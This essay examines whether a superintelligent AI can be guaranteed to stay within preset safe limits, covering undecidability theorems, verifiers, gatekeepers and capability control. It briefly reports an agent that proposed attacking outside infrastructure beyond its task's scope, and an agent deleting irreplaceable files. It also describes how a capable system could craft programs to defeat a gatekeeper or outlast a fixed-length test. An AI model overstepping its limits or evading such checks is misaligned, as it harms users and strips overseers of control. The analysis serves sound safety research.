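# Can a superintelligent system be guaranteed to stay within safe limits set in advance? The arguments on both sides

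## What would it mean to guarantee that a superintelligent system stays within safe limits?

A superintelligent system is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could guarantee, before switching such a system on, that it will keep to limits chosen in advance. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about mathematics, because theorems limit what any checking procedure can do. The answer also matters to people arguing over whether anyone should build such a system at all, and it depends largely on what "guarantee" means. The theorems rule out a promise about every possible program but not a promise about one program whose makers designed it to be checked, and people use the word for both.

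The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a stricter definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), in a review of the book titled *Taking superintelligence seriously*, says Bostrom means a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Both definitions cover a system's abilities but not its goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. If the thesis is right, a developer cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it will behave well.

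A system is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what a stated group of people intend. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, observes that the word "alignment" now covers almost any effort to make the behaviour and values of AI systems good for society. Carlsmith is concerned more narrowly that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity and might be motivated to do it. Safe limits, by contrast, are a set of permitted actions, states or effects that someone fixes before deployment. Engineers call such a set a safety envelope.

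The worry is older than this vocabulary. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener, a mathematician, accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but thought they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master returns. On Wiener's account, being able to stop the machine is not enough, because the operator also needs to learn in time that it should be stopped. He warned that where people cannot interfere, "the purpose put into the machine" has to be the one they truly want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

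Suppose a superintelligent system runs a town's water plant. It reads the sensors, sets the pumps and valves, and writes advice for the staff. It must never let a certain tank overflow.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee requires a proof that a superintelligent system will stay within its limits. A developer's confidence or a long record without failures is not enough.

An absolute guarantee that a water tank will never overflow would have to hold without any assumptions. Nobody can offer that for a physical tank, since a flood can fill it whatever the valves do. An absolute guarantee about the text of a program is more plausible. A mathematician might prove that a particular controller, as written, never issues the command "open inlet" when its reading of the water level is above a certain mark. That proof requires no facts about weather or steel, but any conclusion about the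 water itself would require them.

A conditional guarantee states the conditions it depends on as assumptions. For example, a water tank will not overflow if the sensor is never wrong by more than five centimetres, the inflow never exceeds a known maximum, and the valve closes within ten seconds of the command. The proof consists of calculating how far the water can rise before the valve closes. If the valve sticks, the proof is still valid, but the tank can overflow because one of the assumptions is false.

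A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper bound on the chance of failure, say one in a million per plant per year. It is nearly always conditional too, because the figure depends on assumptions about how often the parts fail. It also weakens with scale. Ten thousand such plants running for ten years make 100,000 plant-years, so the bound on the chance of at least one overflow is 100,000 × 0.000001, or one in ten. Großmann (2026) likewise argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even rare failures of AI systems can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

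### What the guarantee is about

Two valid proofs that a system is safe can prove different things, because a guarantee can concern the system's goals, its outputs, its effects on the world, or the actions that a gatekeeper lets through. A gatekeeper is a component between the system and the machinery that passes on a program or an action only after a successful check.

| Object of the guarantee | What it would mean at the water plant | How the tank could overflow anyway |
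|---|---|---|
| Goals | The system aims to keep the water below the rim | A broken sensor shows a half-empty tank |
| Outputs | The system never issues an instruction that would overfill the tank | The system issues nothing at all while rain fills the tank |
| Actions let through | No "open inlet" command reaches the valve when the level is above the mark | An employee follows the system's written advice and opens a valve by hand |
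| Effects on the world | The water never passes the rim | One of the assumptions behind the proof is false |

The tank can stay within its limit even when the system's goals are bad. Suppose the system aims to run up the town's electricity bill, and overflowing the tank would help. If a float switch shuts the inlet whenever the water reaches the mark, the tank may go years without overflowing. The system is misaligned the whole time, and it may be doing damage in parts of the plant that have no float switch. A system with exactly the same goals as the operators, on the other hand, can still overflow the tank if its sensor is stuck at "half full".

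Großmann concludes that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Großmann also warns that unless someone settles beforehand what the operators intend, almost any bad result can later count as "unintended", and nobody can test alignment. Großmann compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what the person could have known at the time.

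Bostrom's book gave the two broad approaches their usual names. Capability control limits what an AI system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise the methods of capability control, including "boxing", which minimises the system's contact with the outside world; "stunting", which limits its abilities or information; incentives to cooperate; and tripwires, which shut the system down when it crosses some boundary. The float switch is a form of capability control. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same series, covers motivation selection. A developer might write rules or values directly into the system, give it goals that concern only a small part of the world, specify a procedure for working out what people value, or start from a creature with good motives and make it smarter.

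Each approach has a known weakness. A system in a tight box is less useful, and according to the notes on capability control, a less careful developer's unconstrained system might overtake it. Writing values in directly requires working out what people want and coding it precisely, and both look hard. Bostrom, according to the notes, thought the question was which set of methods suits the situation, so a developer may well want to combine capability limits with good goals. Carlsmith still divides the technical problem along these lines, into an AI system's motivations and the options open to it.

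### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

Before anyone can prove something about the tank, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the proof should establish, such as "at every moment, the water level is below five metres". A guarantee about effects also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would relate pump speeds and valve positions to the rate at which the water rises. A guarantee that covers only outputs can sometimes do without a world model, which makes it easier to prove but less informative.

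A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system or an action meets the specification. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that a verifier can check mechanically. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines these notions formally. A finite rulebook $R$ covers a program $p$ if there is a certificate $c$ for which $V(R, p, c) = 1$, where $V$ is a verifier that always stops with an answer. Checking a candidate certificate takes a finite time, but the search for a good one may go on forever. The paper's running example is a program that must never open a safe. A number of steps is enough to certify that a program does open it, because the verifier can run the program for that many steps and check whether the safe has been opened.

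A verifier is sound if it approves only safe programs, and complete if it approves every safe program. If $P$ is the set of programs that really are safe and $A$ is the set that the verifier approves, soundness means $A \subseteq P$ and completeness means $P \subseteq A$. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that refuses everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Safety requires soundness, but without completeness the gatekeeper turns away some harmless commands, and if it turns away enough of them the town has no water. Pérez-Acle therefore describes a more modest target than a correct verdict on every program, namely a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. Programs that the gatekeeper may either admit or refuse can be on the list or off it.

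### "Never" and "eventually"

"The tank must never overflow" is a different kind of requirement from "every household that asks for water must eventually get it". A finite record can prove a violation of the first requirement but not of the second. One photograph of water pouring over the rim is enough to show that the plant has broken the "never" rule. However, no amount of footage can prove that the plant will keep that rule, since the tank might overflow a minute after the camera stops.

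It is harder to check a rule that something must "eventually" happen. A tap that has been dry for a month has not yet broken the rule, because the water may still come. If it does, that doesn't show that the next request will be met. Pérez-Acle finds that, across all possible programs, a checking procedure can confirm every violation of a prohibition but not every case of compliance. For a duty to respond eventually, it cannot confirm all of either. Someone can still prove "never" for a particular controller by reasoning about its code. A deadline also helps, because if every household must get water within an hour, a missed deadline is as visible as a flood.

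Safe limits usually include rules about what a system must never do, and those rules are easy to satisfy on their own. For example, a water tank will not overflow if its inlet is permanently closed, unless rain gets in. It is harder for a system to obey such a rule and still do its job.

Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked on that case for software agents in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They proposed two kinds of constraint. "Dont-disturb" requires a condition that is true at the start to remain true after every action, even if the agent must disobey an order. "Restore" requires only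 that the condition be true again when the agent has finished, and it gives way if the user's goal conflicts with it. Under "restore", for example, an agent could uncompress a file to search it if it compressed the file again afterwards.

The planning program checks each action before adding it to the plan. When deleting a file would violate a constraint, the planner can copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free the space. The check is sometimes more cautious than necessary. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the method, though sound, may therefore be incomplete, and they believed that restoring completeness would take exponential time in the worst case.

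Weld and Etzioni's guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else in the world causes change, and every action has fully predictable effects. These conditions are severe, and rain falling into the tank is enough to break them. The wording of "dont-disturb" also leaves a gap, since it forbids only new violations. An agent that took over the plant with the tank already overflowing would not have to stop the flood. Weld and Etzioni chose this wording because it keeps any set of such constraints consistent with one another. They concluded that the most important assumptions to weaken were those of a static world and complete information.

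### The two sides in December 2026

As of December 2026, no publicly available AI system outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The strongest outperform most specialists at some tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. They also work as agents, writing and running code, calling other software and carrying out long sequences of actions with little supervision. Some have already exceeded limits that they could state. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, added that the task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were doing it, and proposed to continue.

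Those who think a guarantee is possible argue that developers don't have to be able to judge every conceivable program, only to design a single system so that it can be checked and have a gatekeeper reject anything that lacks a proof of safety. A proof can be checked without trusting its author, so a small verifier that people understand could check the work of a system far more capable than they are.

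Those who think a guarantee is impossible answer that a proof covers only the specification and world model that somebody wrote down, and that a superintelligent system will act in situations neither describes. Großmann accepts that narrow guarantees can hold under restricted conditions, but argues that general ones cannot be achieved in open-ended use and that AI safety is an ongoing task that verifying a model will never complete.

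## Do the theorems of Turing and Rice make such a guarantee impossible?

Several researchers have argued that mathematics rules out any guarantee about a superintelligent system. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem and Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, both of which concern what one computer program can determine about another.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts down from ten and exits will stop, while one that keeps adding one to a number will run forever, given unlimited memory. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem correctly in every case. His proof concerns an abstract computer, the Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing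 machine can run the program of any other Turing machine. Programmers call a language Turing-complete if it can express any computation that a Turing machine can perform.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a program $H$ that takes any program $p$ and any input $x$, always stops, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and does the following:

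1. Run $H$ on $p$, with $p$'s own text as the input.
2. If $H$ outputs "halts", loop forever.
3. If $H$ outputs "runs forever", stop.

When $G$ runs on its own text, it loops forever if $H$ outputs "halts" for this case and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". $H$ is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Running a program and waiting can still confirm that it halts, if it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never halt. If one could, running it alongside the program would eventually show whether the program halts, which would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle compares this to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

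Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties that are "semantic", meaning they depend on a program's behaviour rather than its text, and "non-trivial", meaning some programs have them and others don't. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. For example, a computer can check whether a program's text contains a loop instruction, but it cannot check, for every program, whether the program ever prints the letter X. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the printing example alongside a more worrying one, whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed safe set.

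For any program $M$ that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs $M$ and then prints the letter X. The new program prints X exactly when $M$ halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program will print X would solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replaced the letter X with harm to people. They set out the proof in a 2016 preprint and published the paper in a journal under the same title in January 2021. The Max Planck Society announced it to the public in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

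It uses three programs. *Harm* takes a program $R$ and its input $D$, and outputs TRUE if running $R$ on $D$ would harm people and FALSE if it would not. The input can be as complicated as the state of the world. *Control* disables $R$ if *Harm* outputs TRUE and lets it run otherwise. *HaltHarm* takes a Turing machine $T$ and an input $I$, and has two lines:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    1. run T on I
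    2. HarmHumans()
```

Line 1 is harmless, because Alfonseca and colleagues treat a Turing machine as cut off from the outside world. But it may run forever, in which case the computer never reaches line 2. Line 2 is an operation that harms people and finishes in a finite time. *HaltHarm* is therefore safe exactly when $T$ never halts on $I$.

Suppose *Harm* always gave the right answer. We could then find out whether $T$ halts on $I$ by applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* with input $(T, I)$. *Harm* would return TRUE if $T$ halts and FALSE if it doesn't. This would work for every machine and every input, but Turing proved that no program can decide halting in every case, so nobody can write *Harm*. Nobody can write *Control* either, because the programs it disabled would reveal the same answers.

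Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument about a test for all programs to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input can include anything a universal Turing machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. Such a machine could run *HaltHarm*, and they conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

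The result depends as much on the definition of containment as on the assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", so *Control* has to be complete as well as sound. Without completeness, the proof fails. A *Control* that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless will block *HaltHarm* in many cases where $T$ never halts, which is overcautious but harms nobody.

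The machine also has to be able to carry out the harmful operation. A computer at the water plant might be able to run any program, but if it has no connection to the inlet valve, none of those programs can open the valve directly, and nobody needs to work out which of them halt to establish this.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs. They note that engineers already verify software for safety-critical uses such as train scheduling, but only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. They think a superintelligent machine will need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

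### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the mathematics, which it traces to Rice, but objects to the conclusion. The theorem concerns a procedure for judging arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular programs they have chosen to write. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and exits is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

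The logic of this reply is sound. For any single program, either an algorithm that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer about its safety. People may not know which one is right, but undecidability isn't the reason, because it arises only when one algorithm has to handle infinitely many programs.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used now shows that individual cases of an undecidable problem can be solved. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks on its tape among all halting machines with the same number of states. In 2016 nobody knew whether the five-state record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 other machines had resisted analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that judging a superintelligent machine would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver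 Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. It argues that developers could build the machine not to, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation in principle, but people choose what to compute for reasons. This part of the reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run code in general-purpose languages. Letting an agent do that satisfies much of what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a potentially great source of risk. The reply shows that a proof about one chosen system is possible in principle, but not that anyone will find one.

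Melo and colleagues describe how to build a system with such a guarantee. They first prove that no verifier can tell whether any given AI model is aligned. If one existed, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves on at least one input if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". Either verdict would be wrong. They then argue that developers should assemble models from parts instead of trying to align arbitrary models after the fact. If each part is proven aligned, and each way of joining parts is proven to preserve alignment, then every model assembled this way is also proven aligned. This method can produce infinitely many models, though it leaves out many aligned ones.

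They also require that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a computer could in principle test them all with a "judge function" $J(i, o)$, which outputs 1 if the output $o$ is acceptable for the input $i$. Nobody could run that many tests on a large network, so Melo and colleagues propose a filter instead. The filter applies $J$ to each output as the network produces it, and replaces any output that fails with a dummy output that passes. The combined system's outputs therefore always pass $J$, whatever the network does.

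Loops can break this guarantee. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues give the example of a language model, which generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that the marker ever comes, so deployed systems cut the model off after a fixed number of steps. If a developer places the model inside an agent that calls it repeatedly, the agent may still never halt. A judge that has checked only single outputs has also not checked their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

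Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to guarantee that its behavior is decidable. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs some machine $M$ for $n$ steps, opens a safe if $M$ has halted by then, and otherwise exits. It halts on every input, but it opens the safe for some $n$ only if $M$ halts, and always does so for some $n$ if $M$ halts, so no algorithm can determine for every $M$ whether the safe ever opens. Guaranteeing decidability also requires a limit on the size of the input, which Melo and colleagues have in their $L$-bit example. They acknowledge that halting only makes alignment decidable and doesn't produce it, and that the same filter could make a system provably misaligned. The outcome then depends on the judge function, and they regard defining it as the main practical difficulty.

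### What a finite record can settle

The replies from CSER and from Melo and colleagues leave open a practical question about a gatekeeper that must decide which programs written by an AI system may run, when its operators did not choose those programs. Pérez-Acle generously assumes that the gatekeeper knows the rule exactly, can read the code and has unlimited time. He then asks which categories of program are "confirmable", meaning that some procedure eventually accepts every program in the category and never accepts one outside it.

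He studies three rules. The safety rule is that the program never opens the safe. The response rule is that it eventually answers every request. The confidentiality rule concerns a program $p$ that receives a secret bit $h$, either 0 or 1, and publishes a sequence of values $\text{Out}(p, h)$. The program complies if

$$\text{Out}(p, 0) = \text{Out}(p, 1),$$

so that a reader of the published values learns nothing about the secret. The reader in this model sees no clock, and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is merely slow.

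For each rule, Pérez-Acle builds programs around a machine $M$ that may or may not halt, much as Alfonseca and colleagues did. Each program falls into one category if $M$ halts and another if $M$ runs forever. No procedure can confirm every case in which $M$ runs forever, so no procedure can confirm every program that belongs in the second category.

| Rule | What the program does | If $M$ runs forever | If $M$ halts | What no procedure can confirm in full |
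|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Runs $M$, then opens the safe | Complies | Violates | Compliance |
| Confidentiality | Runs $M$, then publishes the secret bit | Complies | Violates | Compliance |
| Confidentiality | Publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0; if the secret is 1, runs $M$ first and then publishes 0 | Violates | Complies | Violations |
| Response | On request number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps and answers unless $M$ has halted | Complies | Violates | Compliance |
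| Response | Runs $M$, then answers | Violates | Complies | Violations |

The table has no row for safety violations because running the program confirms every one of them. A leak can be harder to establish than a break-in. In the third row, a reader who sees a 0 in one run and nothing yet in the other cannot tell whether the other run will also produce a 0.

Pérez-Acle traces all of this to one condition. A category of programs defined by their visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a finite record of events can prove that a program belongs to it and a computer can list the records that do so. The category of programs that open the safe meets this condition, but the category of programs that never open it does not. Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must put the permanently silent program on one side. That side is not confirmable, because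 a program that has done nothing visible so far may still do anything. Every such rule therefore has at least one side that no checkable rulebook can cover exactly.

He therefore advises phrasing a requirement as something the program visibly does. For example, one can confirm that a program follows the rule "Record the water level before sending the first valve command." But such a rule often falls short of what people want, since a program could record the level accurately and then flood the plant.

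CSER distinguishes between arbitrary and particular programs, but one of Pérez-Acle's examples shows that even a particular program can be hard to certify as safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle treats the conjecture as an open problem and notes that nobody knows of a counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$. The program is only a few lines long and all its code is visible, but someone would have to prove the conjecture to certify it as safe. However, nobody has to build this program, and an engineer who wants the safe to stay shut can leave out the instruction that opens it.

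A longer rulebook does not solve the problem either. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain this certificate, because the program would find it and open the safe, making the certificate false. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but the rulebook does not certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier's own code. Adding it to the list of certified programs creates a new rulebook, which fails to certify a new program built in the same way. Pérez-Acle's simulations with random code suggest that such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately, but a capable system trying to defeat a gatekeeper might do so.

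### A list in place of a verdict on everything

A gatekeeper can live with these omissions if nobody needs the programs it leaves out. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem makes this precise. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs, and let $O$ be the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit because people need them. The gatekeeper then needs a set $A$ of programs to admit such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

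A gatekeeper can check whether a program is in the set $A$ instead of determining whether every program is safe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some algorithm can decide membership in such a set. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting indefinitely, the algorithm only needs to confirm the programs that are in the set.

The proof is short. The programs that a working gatekeeper admits form such a list, and a procedure that checks the list can serve as the gatekeeper. The theorem also shows that the impossibility comes from insisting that every safe program get through. That demand means $O = P$, which forces $A = P$, but the safe programs are not confirmable. A guarantee is possible without that demand.

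Pérez-Acle's simplest example of a workable list contains programs of two instructions, which load a number and return it. Engineers use much richer lists. The eBPF system lets people add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, and its verifier rejects any program that it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. In "proof-carrying code", the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. The supplier does the hard part, finding the proof, and a superintelligent supplier might be very good at it.

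The theorem assumes that the forbidden operation has already been specified, and Pérez-Acle notes that a specified event is not a model of harm. The theorem also doesn't show that a checkable list can contain what people would want from a superintelligent system. If no such list contained a useful program, the gatekeeper would be safe but have no practical use.

### Two stronger claims

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI systems and that attempts to force it are futile.

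*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2025 preprint by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, contains a reduction from the halting problem. It describes an agent that simulates a Turing machine $M$. If $M$ halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value, and if $M$ runs forever, they keep changing. The preprint correctly concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle. But it then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent" and infers that nobody can steer an AI system's behaviour.

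Neither step follows. The agent in the proof simulates $M$ because its designer made it do so, and nothing about one chosen agent can be inferred from the result about the whole collection of such agents. Whether an agent's outputs settle is also the wrong property to consider, since they can settle on something harmful or vary forever among harmless answers. An undecidable property is always one that some programs have and others lack, because if every program lacked it, an algorithm that always answered "no" would decide it. Undecidability therefore cannot show that misalignment is inevitable.

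The larger claim assumes that general intelligence requires universality, the ability to express any computation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that weaker systems, such as those limited to arithmetic without multiplication, are predictable but not expressive enough. Even if they are right, universality concerns what a system can compute, while a gatekeeper limits which of the results have any effect. The float switch at the water plant works just as well if nobody can predict what the controller will do.

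They recommend "managed misalignment", a population of AI agents with differing goals in which no agent dominates. To test it, they ran ten debates among language models on ethical questions and analysed 1,029 comments. Open models shifted their opinions more than proprietary ones when some participants argued provocatively. This is evidence about how models behave in debates, but it has no bearing on whether aligned systems can exist.

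In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a narrower theorem, that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define each term exactly. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve, with some probability above zero, every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

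The simplest form of the proof considers a system $A$ that always stops and judges whether programs halt. Consider a program that runs $A$ on the program's own code, loops forever if $A$ outputs "halts", and stops otherwise. An accurate $A$ cannot output "halts", because the program would then loop forever and the output would be false. So the program stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be accurate can follow this proof and conclude that the program halts, but $A$ can never output that conclusion. With suitable changes, the argument also covers programs that enter "harmful" states. Retraining $A$ to handle this program doesn't help, because someone can write another one around the new version. Relaxing the standard of accuracy doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a system whose stated probabilities may be off by as much as 0.25 must still abstain on some program that halts with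 a probability of at least 0.99.

The human proves that the program halts *if* $A$ is accurate, and a system able to write proofs could derive the same conditional statement. The human gets further only by trusting that $A$ is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say that this assumption is crucial and that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a single missed problem is enough to fail it. A system could miss all of these self-referential puzzles and still outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

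The result poses little problem for a gatekeeper. An accurate system that may answer "don't know" is a sound verifier, provided the gatekeeper refuses any program that gets that answer. The theorem then means that the gatekeeper will refuse some harmless programs, which operators can accept if they don't need those programs.

### Where the theorems apply

Pérez-Acle says his results on confirmation apply to a real system if three conditions hold: the system submits code in a language that can express every computation, with no fixed limit on running time; the rule concerns what the code visibly does rather than how its text reads; and every rule needs evidence that a machine can check.

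If the system at the water plant can send only pump speeds and valve positions, it submits no code, and none of these theorems prevents an engineer from proving, given a world model, that every command the gatekeeper passes will keep the tank below its rim. If the system also writes new control software for the plant, all three conditions can hold. When they do, no gatekeeper can admit all the safe software and reject all the unsafe software, but a gatekeeper can still admit software that comes with a proof of safety. If that software can rewrite itself, the proof must also cover the later versions.

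The theorems rule out a general safety test that gives a correct answer for every program. They also rule out a gatekeeper that admits all the safe programs in an unrestricted language and no others. A superintelligent verifier would face the same limits, because it is still a program. The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite, but a correct answer can require far more computation than anyone could carry out.

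The theorems leave open whether a system could be superintelligent while acting only through programs or commands from a checkable list. Alfonseca and colleagues expect such restrictions to make the system useless for the hardest problems, while CSER and Melo and colleagues expect good design to make checking possible. Neither side has proved its view. The answer depends on how much of what people want from such a system can be proved safe, and on how much effort finding those proofs would take.

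## When a guarantee is possible in principle, can it be computed in practice?

The undecidability results assume a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ states. If it runs for $2^m$ steps without outside input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Running a program on that machine for $2^m$ steps is therefore enough to find out whether it will ever open the safe.

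The number of steps, $2^m$ for $m$ bits of memory, is too large to be practical even for a tiny memory. For 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, it is roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$, while the observable universe contains around $10^{80}$ atoms. An ordinary laptop has more than a hundred billion bits.

### Checking a program faster than running it

Perhaps a clever checker could read the code and reach the answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always do so. Suppose the rule covers only the first $T$ steps, as it would if the gatekeeper stopped every program after that. For any checker $D$ that claims to judge every program correctly, one can write a program $d_T$ that does the following:

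1. Run $D$ on $d_T$'s own code, with time limit $T$.
2. If $D$ outputs "permitted", open the safe.
3. If $D$ outputs "forbidden", do nothing.

If $D$ finishes early enough for $d_T$ to act within the limit, its verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore be so slow that $d_T$ runs out of time. In symbols,

$$c_D \, g(t_D + \ell_T) \ge T - c_0,$$

where $t_D$ is the time $D$ spends on $d_T$, $\ell_T$ is the length of $D$'s input, $g$ is the overhead of running one program inside another, and $c_D$ and $c_0$ are constants. On a standard model of a computer $g$ is linear, so $t_D$ has to grow in proportion to $T$. The troublesome program stays short, because its code grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

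The same argument shows that a checker that is always right about programs using $m$ bits of memory needs at least roughly $m$ bits itself. It also shows that, in the worst case, checking a program in advance is no faster than using a sandbox, which runs the program in isolation for $T$ steps and blocks the forbidden operation if it comes up.

Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time about the programs written against them. But the theorem covers only checkers that must always give a correct verdict. A sound verifier that may decline to answer can refuse $d_T$ at once.

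### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Nobody would write $d_T$ by accident, so Pérez-Acle tested how often the problem arises without an adversary by generating 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and running each for a limited number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

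At least for programs like these, then, the hard cases are the ones designed to defeat the test, not the typical ones. But a random string of 24 instructions has little in common with useful software. And for any fixed test length, someone can write a program that waits one step longer. A superintelligent system that knew the length of the test could easily do this.

Running the test for more steps also didn't remove every error. Under the confidentiality rule, it still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. The wrongly rejected programs publish the same endless sequence whichever secret they receive, but at different speeds, so whenever the test stops, one run has published more than the other.

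Sound methods worked well on very small programs. Of all 483,641 valid programs with one to four instructions, they determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and made no mistakes. Cruder methods recognize a smaller share of safe systems as the systems grow. Pérez-Acle also enumerated every possible system with three, four or five states. The simple rule "admit it if the forbidden operation appears nowhere" admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state systems but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

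### Why neural networks are hard to verify

An ordinary neural network always stops, so undecidability is not a problem, but checking what it does on every input can still take too long. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, x)$ for a weighted sum $x$ of their inputs. The verification problem is to determine whether any input in a given range makes a given network's outputs break a given condition.

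In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex verifier, proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is an input that breaks the condition. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

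The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for example "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. For this clause, a ReLU unit can compute

$$\max(0,\ b - a - c),$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, two more units per variable compute $\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. If the network adds up each kind of term, some input makes both sums zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

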